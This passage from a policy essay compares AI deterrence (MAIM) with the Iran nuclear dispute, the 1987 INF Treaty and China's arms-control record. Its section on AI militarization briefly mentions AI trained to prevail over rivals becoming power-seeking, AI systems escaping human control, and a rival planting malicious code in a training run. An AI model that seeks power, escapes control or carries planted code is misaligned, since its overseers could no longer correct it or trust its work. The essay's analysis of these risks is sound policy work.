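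An explosion wrecked a centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz in July 2020, and Iran announced that it would build a replacement inside the nearby mountains. In November gunmen or a remote-controlled weapon, depending on the account, killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the scientist whom Western agencies regarded as the head of the old weapons program. Within days Iran's parliament passed a law requiring enrichment to 20 percent and an end to the Additional Protocol unless sanctions were lifted. Legislators had been considering the bill since August, and Rouhani opposed it, so the killing probably sped up the law rather than causing it. Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. Since then the IAEA has been unable to enter Iran's centrifuge workshops, and it no longer knows how many centrifuges the country has.

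On 6 April 2021 the parties opened talks in Vienna on restoring the deal. Five days later an explosion cut the power at Natanz, and within a week Iran was enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time. Reaching that level takes about 99 percent of the separative work needed for weapons-grade material. In June an attack on a centrifuge workshop at Karaj destroyed an IAEA camera. Iran removed the remaining cameras and refused to let the agency replace them until December, saying it was investigating whether saboteurs had used them. Most accounts attribute these attacks to Israel, which opposed the deal that Washington was trying to restore.

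The Vienna talks failed in 2022. The Biden administration was willing to accept enrichment within the old limits, and Iran badly needed sanctions relief. But Iran wanted a guarantee that no future president would withdraw again, which no president could give. It also wanted the IAEA to close an investigation into undeclared nuclear material.

### The strikes of June 2025

Trump reopened talks with Iran in the spring of 2025, and the two sides held five rounds (Ebrahim and Salem, 2026, *Trump confirms more talks with Iran as Tehran stands firm*). The main obstacle was an American demand that Iran stop enriching uranium on its own soil (Reuters, *Trump curiosity, Araqchi defiance shape Thursday's US-Iran nuclear talks narrative*). On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which inspectors check its nuclear material. Israel began bombing the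 next day, two days before a planned sixth round, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June.

Until that week, inspectors had been visiting Iranian facilities almost every day. The agency estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, of which it had verified 432.9 kilograms. If enriched further, this would be enough for about ten bombs by the agency's standard, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog report says Iran must allow inspections*. The agency and Western governments believe that most of the uranium survived.

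The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety by the end of June, and on 2 July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, and Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, signed an agreement in Cairo on 9 September to restart inspections. But Britain, France and Germany had already triggered the snapback of UN sanctions. Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* says they did so because Iran would not meet the Americans directly, resume full cooperation or account for its uranium enriched to 60 percent. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that the sanctions returned on 28 September and that Iran responded by saying it would suspend the Cairo arrangement.

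In November, Grossi told the IAEA's board that inspectors were back at many of the undamaged sites, though Iran had not let them see the bombed ones (IAEA, 2025). The next day the board passed a resolution demanding more information about the uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over. According to FDD (2026), a Washington policy institute that favors a hard line on Iran, Iran later stopped visits to the undamaged sites too, except Bushehr, which it keeps open to inspectors at Russia's insistence.

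### The war of 2026

Talks resumed in February 2026 with an American aircraft carrier off the Iranian coast. Araghchi called "refraining from threats and pressure" a prerequisite for any dialogue, according to KIOS's *U.S. holds indirect talks with Iran, with a U.S. military commander present* (2026), but his government negotiated anyway. Reuters reported that Iran was considering sending half of its highly enriched uranium abroad and diluting the rest if Washington recognized its right to enrich. After a session in Geneva on 26 February, the Omani mediator spoke of "significant progress" and announced technical talks for the following week. But Iranian state television said Iran would keep enriching and would not send its uranium abroad, according to KIOS's *U.S.-Iran nuclear talks wrap up with no announcement of a deal* (2026). On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked. Their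 first strikes killed Khamenei, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes.

Pakistan and Qatar helped arrange an accord in June that halted the fighting and called for talks on enrichment and the stockpile. Vice President Vance said inspectors would return, but Iran's foreign ministry said it would deal with the IAEA only under its existing safeguards agreement and its own laws. The Week's *Nuclear inspections, frozen assets, Strait of Hormuz* (2026) lists this among the main points of disagreement. The truce later broke down. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in early September the United States destroyed five Iranian tankers and Iran struck American targets in Jordan.

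That same week the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, as Murphy (2026) reported for Reuters. The vote was 23 to 3, with China and Russia among those opposed, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA reports Iran nuclear program to UN Security Council*.

By mid-November the agency could not locate the 60 percent uranium or another 8,599.6 kilograms enriched to lower levels. It was also worried about a newer enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared in June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit on the day Israel attacked. They have never seen the plant, and the agency said in its June 2026 report that it does not know exactly where it is. Satellite images show regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels where Iran is thought to store its most enriched material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks*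 (2026).

On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal and moved Vance to domestic work. Arab News' *Iran says Pakistan, Qatar still relaying proposals to US* reports that mediators were still carrying proposals at the end of the month, but the two sides disagreed about the order of steps. The United States wanted the nuclear program included in the first talks. Iran had sent a nuclear proposal through Qatar but would discuss it only after the United States met its conditions, including lifting a naval blockade.

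### Three explanations and the dates

One explanation of the JCPOA is that coercion led Iran to negotiate. Another is that Iran agreed because Washington accepted some enrichment. A third view, about the nuclear program as a whole, is that sabotage and strikes drove it into hiding and caused inspectors to lose access. Conditions differed enough from one period to the next to test all three views.

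| Period | Pressure on Iran | American position on enrichment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–05 | Fear of invasion and UN referral | None | Temporary suspension |
| 2006–12 | UN sanctions, Stuxnet, killings, then oil sanctions | Stop before serious talks | More centrifuges, no deal |
| 2013–15 | Oil sanctions | Limited enrichment | Interim deal and JCPOA |
| 2018–20 | Harsher sanctions, sabotage | None | Iran exceeds the limits |
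| 2021–22 | Sanctions, sabotage | Limited enrichment | Talks but no deal |
| 2025–26 | Sanctions, two bombing campaigns | None | Talks but no deal, most inspections end |

Iran did not concede most when the pressure was greatest, which suggests that coercion alone does not produce agreement. The sanctions after 2018 were harsher than those of 2012, and the strikes of 2025 did far more damage than Stuxnet, but neither led to a deal. Pressure does seem to bring Iran to negotiations, since it negotiated in February 2026 despite objecting to threats. The oil sanctions also gave Washington something valuable to trade, because a government can lift sanctions in stages as the other side complies. It cannot reverse the killing of a scientist or the destruction of a centrifuge. It can only promise to stop, which is hard to do if it has never admitted the sabotage.

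The American concession matches the timing better. Talks failed in 2005 and 2025 over a demand for no enrichment, and they succeeded after Burns dropped that demand in 2013. But the concession was not enough in 2021 and 2022, when Iran no longer trusted the United States to keep a deal. No one can cleanly separate the effect of the 2013 concession from that of the sanctions, because both were in place at the same time. The 2015 deal allowed Iran to enrich with more centrifuges than the number it had proposed starting with in 2005. Ten years of pressure may therefore seem to have achieved little, although the 2005 offer contained no lasting cap, and the inspections Iran accepted in 2015 went much further.

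Sabotage led Iran to restrict inspectors' access at Karaj in 2021, and after the strikes of 2025 inspectors lost nearly all their access. But Iran has also cut access after purely diplomatic setbacks, in 2006 and again in November 2025, because withdrawing cooperation is one of the few ways it can respond to almost any kind of pressure. Sabotage has also driven work underground, most clearly at the mountain site near Natanz. According to Sky News Arabia, in November 2026 Trump named this site, which he called Pickaxe Mountain, as the place he would bomb if he attacked again.

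The bombing gave Iran a reason to keep inspectors out that was separate from retaliation. Iranian officials say the United States can see what inspectors learn and may use it to choose targets. ABNA, an Iranian outlet, sets out this argument at length in *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*. Washington made the argument easier to believe by offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran said the reward might tempt inspectors to spy, and Grossi promised to protect confidential information, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Iraq faced the same trade-off between transparency and security in the 1990s, but in Iran's case foreign governments had already bombed the sites in question.

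The United States and its European allies answer that nothing technical prevents inspectors from returning. A joint statement published by the UK government (2026) says that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards obligations "under any circumstances". They are right about the law, and Grossi agrees. But Iran's envoy to the agency, Reza Najafi, says that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). He has a point, because inspectors were working in Iran until the day the bombing began.

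It is less clear that the strikes have produced a secret program. Grossi said in October 2026 that he had seen no sign of Iran trying to repair or rebuild the damaged plants, according to the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. That is somewhat reassuring, but Iran would be least likely to do secret work at the plants he can see by satellite.

Iranian records would help most in deciding between the explanations. They could show whether Khamenei approved the Oman talks because oil income was collapsing, which would suggest that coercion mattered more, or held back until he heard that Washington would accept enrichment, which would suggest that the concession did. They could also show whether officials had planned to enrich to 60 percent before the April 2021 explosion. Future talks could provide evidence too. If Washington accepted limited enrichment but kept the threat of attack, and Iran then readmitted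 inspectors, the concession would look decisive. If Iran still kept them out until the threat ended, as it says it will, the strikes would look like the main obstacle.

On the evidence so far, the JCPOA probably needed both the oil sanctions and the concession. The sabotage before 2013 may have bought some time and did not prevent a deal, but there is little sign that it helped bring one about.

### What carries over to AI

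Hendrycks and Khoja made their comparison in September 2025, three months after the first strikes. They used it only to illustrate preemption, and Iran does show that states will attack a project they fear. They could also count the strikes as a success for the minimal form of MAIM, since Iran says it no longer enriches uranium. But five months after they made the comparison, the United States and Israel thought it necessary to attack again. The first strikes had not removed the uranium or what Iranian scientists knew. The case is also discouraging for those who hope that MAIM will lead to verification, because the attacks ended most of the verification that already existed.

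Iran is much weaker than the countries that attacked it. It could not bomb an American enrichment plant, and it had no nuclear weapons to deter strikes on its own plants. The United States and China could each expect severe retaliation, possibly nuclear, for bombing the other's data centers, so both would have more reason to hold back. Even Iran hurt its attackers by closing the Strait of Hormuz, and Vance blamed the war for his party's losses in the November elections. A supporter of MAIM can find some hope in the more equal balance between two AI powers. They could offer each other access to their sites, which would be easier to justify at home than the one-sided inspections in Iran.

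The dispute over Iran has also taken place under a treaty. Iran's safeguards agreement has been in force since 1974, and the IAEA had decades of experience counting uranium there. Even after the strikes, the agency could say to a tenth of a kilogram how much uranium it could no longer verify, which sites it needed to enter and which legal duties still applied. No such inspectorate exists for AI. If sabotage came first, the two governments would have to design one while repairing the damage and questioning the motives of each other's inspectors. They would also have no agreed record of what either side had before the attack.

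Uranium is also far easier to measure than progress in AI. The separative work needed for a bomb is fixed by physics, so a cap on centrifuges gave a year's warning for as long as it held. A cap on chips would give less warning as algorithms improved. Suppose it left a state needing 12 months to train a forbidden model. If the threefold yearly fall in training costs assumed earlier came from better algorithms, the same chips could do it in four months a year later, and in about 40 days the year after that. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the cap, and the two sides would have to agree each time on how far algorithms had advanced. A developer can also copy a model's weights to another site before the first one is hit, whereas a stock of uranium can only be moved.

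Some of the Iranian experience applies to AI. Chip export controls are AI's closest equivalent to the oil sanctions, because a government can relax them step by step in return for inspections. Sabotage gives it nothing comparable to offer in exchange. The dispute over where to draw MAIM's red line also closely resembles the one over enrichment. Demanding that China give up advanced AI altogether would resemble the demand for no enrichment, which Iran refused under every kind of pressure, while demanding that it give up only intelligence recursion would be closer to the 2015 deal.

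A state considering restraint also has to believe that restraint will spare it from attack. Israel struck Iran in June 2025, two days before a scheduled round of talks, and the attack of February 2026 came days before technical talks that the mediator had announced. Even if there were military reasons for the timing, these attacks would give a Chinese official reason to doubt that negotiating offers any protection.

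The explosion at Natanz in April 2021 came while Washington was trying to revive the nuclear deal, and the saboteur was probably an American ally that wanted the deal to fail. MAIM's plans for escalation ladders do not cover this danger. In AI, a third government that feared being left out of an American-Chinese agreement could sabotage a data center during the talks. Because cyberattacks are hard to trace, the victim might well blame the government it was negotiating with.

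## The 1987 missile treaty and common security as an alternative to deterrence

In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty also let each side post inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, which no earlier arms treaty had allowed. It came four years after one of the most frightening periods of the Cold War. People who believe pressure leads to arms control consider the treaty their best example, because NATO had sent new missiles to Europe partly to make the Soviet Union bargain. Their opponents think the missiles delayed the treaty, which became possible only when Soviet leaders began to think differently about security.

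### Weakness or fear

Robert Jervis compared two models of rivalry in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, the rival is ambitious and keeps testing how much it can get. If a state gives way over something small, the rival expects it to give way over something large, so concessions encourage aggression. In the spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. Each arms for defense, knows that its own motives are peaceful, and assumes that the other side knows this too. When the other side arms in reply, each concludes that the other must be preparing to attack.

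An example with invented numbers shows how the mistake grows. A government thinks there is a 20 percent chance that its rival is ambitious and an 80 percent chance that it is only afraid. The government deploys some missiles as a precaution, and the rival does the same. Either kind of rival would have had a 90 percent chance of responding this way, so the response is no evidence of ambition and the government should keep its estimate at 20 percent. But the government believes that a fearful rival would have recognized its missiles as defensive and would have had only a 30 percent chance of responding with its own. It therefore raises its estimate to 43 percent (0.18 out of 0.42). After another such exchange, the estimate reaches 69 percent.

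Such an error can change policy. Suppose that reassuring an ambitious rival would do the government 10 units of harm, and threatening a fearful one would do it 4. Threats are then the better choice only if the chance that the rival is ambitious is above about 29 percent. At 20 percent the government should have tried reassurance, but after one exchange it thinks reassurance would be reckless.

Jervis did not claim that either model is always right. The two models imply opposite policies, so a government has to judge which kind of rival it faces, often from behavior that fits both.

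### The charge that deterrence prolonged the Cold War

Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein made the historical case against deterrence in *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994). Using interviews and newly opened documents, they reconstructed the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the superpower crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1973. They accept that the existence of nuclear weapons made leaders careful, but they think the strategy of building up forces and issuing threats provoked the confrontations it was supposed to prevent.

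In 1961 the Kennedy administration boasted of its nuclear lead and was going ahead with plans to put missiles in Turkey. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly in response and partly to protect it from invasion. In 1973 the United States put its forces on worldwide alert to keep Soviet troops out of Egypt. Lebow and Stein concluded that Brezhnev had not meant to send them and the alert mainly puzzled and angered the Soviet leadership.

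They also argue that the American arms build-up that began in the late 1970s prolonged the Cold War. They found no jump in Soviet military spending in response, as there should have been if the build-up had bankrupted the Soviet Union. They think American hostility made life harder for Soviet reformers, who had to justify conciliating a government that was arming against their country.

The argument about Cuba is fairly well documented, but the one about the 1980s is harder to establish because it depends on what Soviet politics would have been like without the build-up. Much of the testimony also comes from reformers, who had reason to deny that American pressure deserved the credit.

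### Common security

Common security is the view that rivals can be safe only with each other, so reassurance should replace threats. A commission led by the former Swedish prime minister Olof Palme made the phrase famous in its 1982 report, *Common Security*. The commission's members included Cyrus Vance, a former American secretary of state, and Georgi Arbatov, who ran the Soviet Union's main institute for studying the United States. They wanted security to rest on "a commitment to joint survival rather than on a threat of mutual destruction".

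The commission wanted both sides to reduce their arms together to roughly equal levels, and held that no state could make itself safe by seeking superiority. It also proposed removing short-range nuclear weapons from a zone 150 kilometers wide on each side of the line between the alliances in central Europe. Commanders with nuclear artillery near the front might have to fire it in the first days of a war or lose it, and pulling it back would give governments on both sides time to think.

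The commission also advised governments not to make arms talks depend on political events elsewhere. This nearly reverses Gavin's claim that political accommodation has to come first. The advice was also awkward in 1982, when Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan and Poland was under martial law. Critics could reasonably ask why a government that used force against its neighbors would feel obliged to protect its enemies' security.

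### Missiles, a walkout and a war scare

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any country in Western Europe but could not reach most of the United States. West European governments worried that the United States would not risk its own cities to answer an attack on theirs. In December 1979 NATO decided to install 572 American missiles starting in 1983, and offered to negotiate limits in the meantime. It openly used the planned deployment as leverage to get a treaty.

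Talks opened in November 1981. President Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of this kind, a proposal known as the zero option. Moscow refused to trade hundreds of working missiles for some that did not yet exist, as several American officials who backed the offer had expected. The following July the chief negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, agreed on a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe during a walk in the mountains near Geneva, but both governments rejected it.

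On 22 November 1983 the West German parliament approved the deployment, and the next day the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles. Talks on long-range weapons stopped in December. The United States and the Soviet Union then went more than a year without negotiating over nuclear arms, the sort of result that opponents of deterrence predict.

Relations were already bad in 1983. In March, Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop missile defenses, some of them based in space. In September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In November a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft in Eastern Europe on higher alert. An American review in 1990 concluded that the Soviet fear of an attack had probably been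 genuine. The historian Simon Miles disputes this in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was imminent.

Even if Miles is right, the episode mattered because of its effect on Reagan. That November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that Americans ought to tell them nobody intended to attack. In January 1984 he gave a warmer speech. He had come close to Jervis's spiral model on his own, though he did not stop the deployment.

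The Soviet government, which had walked out of earlier talks, agreed to new ones in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power and while NATO's missiles were still arriving. The walkout therefore shows that a threat can interrupt negotiations, but not that it will end them.

### What Gorbachev gave up

Gorbachev paused the deployment of SS-20s in Europe in April 1985. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he no longer asked for British and French missiles to count in the totals, and he and Reagan agreed in outline to remove their own intermediate-range missiles from Europe. But he made the deal depend on limits to SDI, which Reagan refused. In February 1987 he dropped that condition. He then offered to include shorter-range missiles, in which the Soviet Union had a large lead, and in July he accepted a worldwide ban.

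Gorbachev had ended up with something close to Reagan's 1981 offer. By the treaty's 1991 deadline, the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American.

Inspectors checked each side's declared missiles, watched their destruction, and for 13 years could return to declared sites at short notice. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one at Magna in Utah. Votkinsk still made a legal long-range missile that looked partly like the banned SS-20, so the treaty let the Americans scan large containers leaving the gate to check for banned missiles without touring the factory.

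The United States first asked for the right to inspect any suspicious site. When the Soviet Union seemed willing to agree in 1987, American intelligence agencies and defense companies realized that Soviet inspectors would have the same right, and the United States settled for narrower inspection rights. The transparency-security trade-off can make a government wary of inspection even when it was the one demanding it.

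### Pressure, decline and ideas

Western pressure explains why the United States had something to trade. This explanation also passes one of the tests set out at the start, that the threatened government should cite its own vulnerability. Soviet leaders feared that the Pershing II missiles in West Germany could strike their command posts within about ten minutes, and Gorbachev wrote in his memoirs that the treaty had removed a pistol held to his country's head. But the same missiles were in place in 1984, when Moscow conceded nothing. Pressure also doesn't explain well why Gorbachev gave up more than NATO had originally demanded, and SDI, the form of pressure that worried him most, blocked the deal at Reykjavik.

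Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth stress economic decline in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000). Soviet growth had been slowing since the 1970s, the armed forces took a much larger share of national income than in the United States, and Soviet industry was cut off from the international production that was changing Western technology. They argue that new ideas spread because the old policy had become too expensive, which would explain why so few generals and party conservatives tried to stop Gorbachev. Their account explains the treaty itself less well. Intermediate-range missiles were a small part of the military budget, so destroying them saved little, and military spending did not begin to fall until about 1989. Decline also does not determine how a government responds, since Gorbachev's predecessors knew of the slowdown and stayed in the arms race.

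The third explanation is that Gorbachev believed in something like common security. Arbatov and others brought him the idea, and he used its language in public. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista traces how contacts between Soviet and Western scientists influenced Soviet policy. In February 1987, for example, the physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, argued at a Moscow conference for separating missile cuts from SDI. Gorbachev did so two weeks later. This belief best explains the unequal cuts and the inspectors, since a leader who doesn't expect an attack has less to fear from either. But the Palme Commission had published its report five years earlier, and Soviet leaders ignored it then. Ideas alone do not explain why a believer came to power in 1985, or why his colleagues let him act. The United States also did not adopt common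 security. Reagan kept SDI, and both countries kept thousands of long-range warheads.

Most likely, decline made Soviet leaders look for a way out, and Gorbachev's beliefs led him to one that his predecessors would have rejected. NATO's missiles helped set the treaty's terms. A defender of MAIM can fairly point out that a threat coexisted here with a closely inspected treaty. But NATO never attacked an SS-20, and it could destroy its own missiles in exchange.

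The treaty outlasted the Soviet Union by more than 27 years, though its inspections ended on schedule in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and said that American missile-defense launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. The United States also objected that the treaty did not bind China, and it withdrew in August 2019.

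### How threats of sabotage could poison AI talks

The INF case suggests a drawback of secrecy that supporters of MAIM seldom consider. Gorbachev's advisers had known Western scientists for years before their advice mattered. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that AI is still fairly open, with researchers moving between leading laboratories and countries and many developers publishing their models' weights. A government that expected sabotage would have good reason to screen foreign staff, restrict travel and stop publication. It would then lose the people best placed to tell it whether the other side was serious.

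Sabotage would probably also bring soldiers and intelligence officers into AI development. Delaney notes that private companies make many of the key decisions in the United States, but expects the government to become more active if China attacks. Inspectors can enter a commercial data center with the owner's permission and some protection for trade secrets, but they would have a much harder time entering one run by a defense ministry.

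Militarization might also affect the AI systems themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that states under a deterrence regime would want AI that strongly favors its own side, monitors the rival and pushes back against it. Training systems to prevail over a powerful enemy could encourage them to seek power, which is one of the ways people fear losing control of AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that states would train AI to serve their own interests anyway, so the extra danger is uncertain.

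Threats also strengthen hawks, the officials who favor confrontation. Delaney thinks that even if negotiation were in America's interest, giving in to sabotage might look so weak that hawks would win the argument. Hawks in one country can also cite statements made in the other. Katzke and Futerman point to a 2024 essay in which Amodei hoped that democracies would use AI for "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991" (the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991). A Chinese official who wanted to strike American data centers could quote that essay in support.

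Distrust of inspectors could be worse for AI than it was in Iraq or Iran. Host governments there mainly feared that inspectors would pass on what they saw, but verifying AI may require inspectors to connect devices to the machines. Delaney raises the possibility that China could plant malicious code in an American training run, or just claim to have done so, and the Americans could then no longer trust their own model for sensitive work. After one such incident, an owner would be suspicious of connecting any foreign device.

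Mazarr quotes a ChatGPT summary of his argument, according to which strategies of threat and enforced limits encourage "secrecy, arms racing, and crisis instability". He liked the summary, but neither it nor the reasoning above is evidence about AI, since no government has yet openly adopted MAIM. History broadly supports the argument, most directly in the loss of inspectors after the strikes on Iran. But the INF Treaty shows that talks can recover within a few years.

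### The reply that rivals will spy anyway

MAIM is usually defended on the grounds that a race would be dangerous without it, and the same defense applies to these objections. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that intelligence agencies need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, and military cyber units need little excuse to prepare attacks on its data centers, since this is their job even when the stakes are low. They add that a state with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' models. On this view, agreed rules can only reduce an existing danger.

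They are probably right about the spies. A policy of reassurance would not stop either government from preparing attacks. Their reply is less convincing about public threats. Both superpowers always had plans to attack each other's missiles, but the Soviet delegation left the talks because of a visible deployment that a parliament had approved. A government can ignore preparations that its public never hears about, but it has to respond once its rival announces them as doctrine.

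Agreed rules can help or harm, depending on what they permit. A hotline, or a promise to spare power grids and hospitals, reduces the harm from sabotage without making it more acceptable. Hendrycks and Khoja also want international norms to become more tolerant of sabotage carried out in self-defense, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. Such a norm could prevent a disproportionate response to a small attack, but it could also make the first attack easier to order. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the system works only if the important people on both sides already believe in it, and recall a saying from nuclear crises that someone always fails to get the word.

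### Resilience in place of threats

Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear peace, because it makes striking first the normal way to enforce the rules. His Resilient Equilibrium would combine promises and protections with enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences. The United States would also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, so that others did not expect to be subjugated. It would work with China against shared dangers, such as terrorists making biological weapons.

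He expects AI to cause a series of separate emergencies, such as an engineered pathogen or a system that escapes control. Neither country could solve these by bombing the other's data centers. He also points out that scientific discoveries need testing and factories take time to build, so a lead in AI will turn into power only slowly.

Mazarr admits that promises would not be enough, because the two governments trust each other too little. He also says his assessment could change if one clear threshold appeared and a side faced strategic defeat. Measures that protect a capability can also make it harder to reassure rivals. By his reasoning, the SS-20 should have calmed neighboring countries because it was mobile and therefore hard to destroy, but it alarmed them because of what it could hit. A rival that sees the United States dispersing, hiding and fortifying its AI projects may likewise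 wonder what they are for. On dispersal abroad, Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that today's investments could create dependence on other countries that is costly or impossible to reverse.

Frelinger and Mueller ask less of China. Under their AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, the United States would make its AI industry resilient, develop ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, and keep its options open however the technology develops. It would not try to win the race or slow it. The plan makes most sense if a lead in AI is not decisive in war. It may not be, because, as Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* points out, enemies learn to act unpredictably, so even a perfect intelligence would sometimes lose to them.

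The plan has the advantage of not depending on China to keep a promise. But it offers little protection against a rival's AI that escapes human control, since it relies on resilience to whatever comes out of the rival's data center. It also provides no extra time for safety research, and that time is the main thing supporters of limits want.

### Changing what restraint is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum want states to cooperate, on the ground that racing is worse for the racer than it looks. In the table that they use to present the case for racing, a state always does better to race. They revise its scores for the dangers of racing, the doubtful value of winning and the benefits of cooperation:

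| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

A state now does best by holding back if its rival does, and by racing if its rival races. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 5p and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so restraint is better when p is above 1/3. Sabotage was supposed to achieve a similar result by making racing alone less valuable, but this change makes restraint more valuable instead, without an attack.

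People dispute even the order of these scores. If racing alone could bring lasting dominance and a government valued that at 6, racing would again be the better choice whatever its rival did. A RAND game theory study of the same choice found that the race to AGI could become a prisoner's dilemma. In a related RAND model, the outcome depends on how states weigh the perceived benefits of arriving first against the perceived risks. Persuading governments that the risks are real may therefore encourage cooperation as much as any treaty clause would.

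Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that talk of a race can start one, since a state that begins racing gives its rival a reason to follow. They wrote in 2025 that no race to AGI was yet under way and noted that governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. That claim is harder to maintain now that President Trump has said, in September 2026, that whoever wins AI wins.

They do not reject deterrence outright, but they leave open whether states should try it. Deterrence might give researchers more time, and cooperation might help them use it better, so each would make the other more valuable. But sabotage could slow the largest projects only for some years, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without huge data centers. And if the threats caused too much hostility, they could destroy most of the cooperation.

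### When a state defects

A government that promises restraint and then breaks its word is a problem for all these alternatives. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to small violations. They suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point but admit few people have worked out concrete proposals.

The danger depends on how large a head start the defector gains. Suppose inspectors need five months to discover a secret project, and the other state needs three more to reassemble its teams and restart its own. The defector then leads by eight months. The other state can survive that and catch up if AI turns into military power as slowly as Mazarr expects, but it cannot catch up if an intelligence recursion can produce superintelligence within those months. Faster detection and keeping staff and chips ready to resume help in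 both cases.

The United States had plenty of time to respond to the Russian missile. It withdrew from the INF Treaty five years after publicly accusing Russia of violating it, which freed it to build similar missiles. It had no need to attack the Russian missiles, because they did not threaten to make American nuclear forces useless. By contrast, a government that discovered a secret bid for superintelligence might feel that it had only weeks to respond.

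Supporters of common security therefore have to say what they would do in those weeks. If they rule out sabotage even then, they are relying on a slow and uneven transition. If they would allow it after inspectors had confirmed a serious violation, they accept part of MAIM, but they would threaten a state only for breaking a limit it had agreed to. Such a threat should do less harm to negotiations, because a government that means to comply has less reason to fear it. But it can take effect only after the two sides have set up inspections, so it cannot persuade them to negotiate in the first place.

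## China's record on arms control and transparency

Any agreement to limit AI would need China to let outsiders check what it is doing, and its record on this is uneven. It has never said how many nuclear warheads it has, but it has let international inspectors into its chemical industry hundreds of times. Some Western strategists still doubt that it would ever accept checks on AI. They argue that Chinese strategic culture, the habits of thought about war that leaders inherit, values concealment and treats inspection as something strong powers impose on weak ones. If they are right, neither threats nor reassurance will produce verified limits.

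### From rejection to membership

In July 1963 China denounced the Limited Test Ban Treaty as a "big fraud" and called for a world conference to abolish nuclear weapons. Three governments that already had the bomb had written the treaty. China was 15 months from its first test, which would be in the atmosphere, so signing would have ended its program. France also refused to sign.

China also faced threats of preventive attack in the 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses American records to show that Kennedy told his negotiator at the test-ban talks to find out whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese program or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. In 1969, after deadly border clashes, Soviet officials hinted that they might bomb China's nuclear sites. The threat led Beijing to agree to border talks and to harden its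 nuclear program, but not to offer limits on its weapons. Beijing went on moving weapons plants into the remote interior, including a plutonium plant inside a mountain near Chongqing.

China joined the main disarmament forum in Geneva in 1980. It had once condemned the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as a superpower plot, but it joined the treaty in March 1992. Joining required few concessions, because China was one of the five nuclear powers the treaty recognizes and did not have to open its military sites to inspection.

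The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 required a greater concession from China. China had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000, so a ban preserved an American advantage in weapons design. China stopped testing that July and signed in September, though neither country has ratified the treaty.

### The inspections China accepted

In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China eventually agreed to a search in a Saudi port, with American advisers present. The searchers found none of the chemicals, but Washington refused to apologize. Chinese negotiators could cite the episode as a reason why American intelligence should not determine who gets inspected.

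Zou Yunhua, who took part in the nuclear test-ban talks for China, explains in *China and the CTBT Negotiations* (1998) that Beijing feared a few technically advanced states would abuse their own intelligence to demand inspections of others. China wanted any on-site inspection to need a two-thirds vote of the treaty's 51-member council but settled for 30 votes.

China accepts much more inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 on-site inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial plants, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), the government's first white paper on arms control in 20 years. The convention applies the same rules to every member, an international organization sends the inspectors, and a plant may cover equipment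 unrelated to the treaty. China also benefits because the convention obliges Japan to destroy the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

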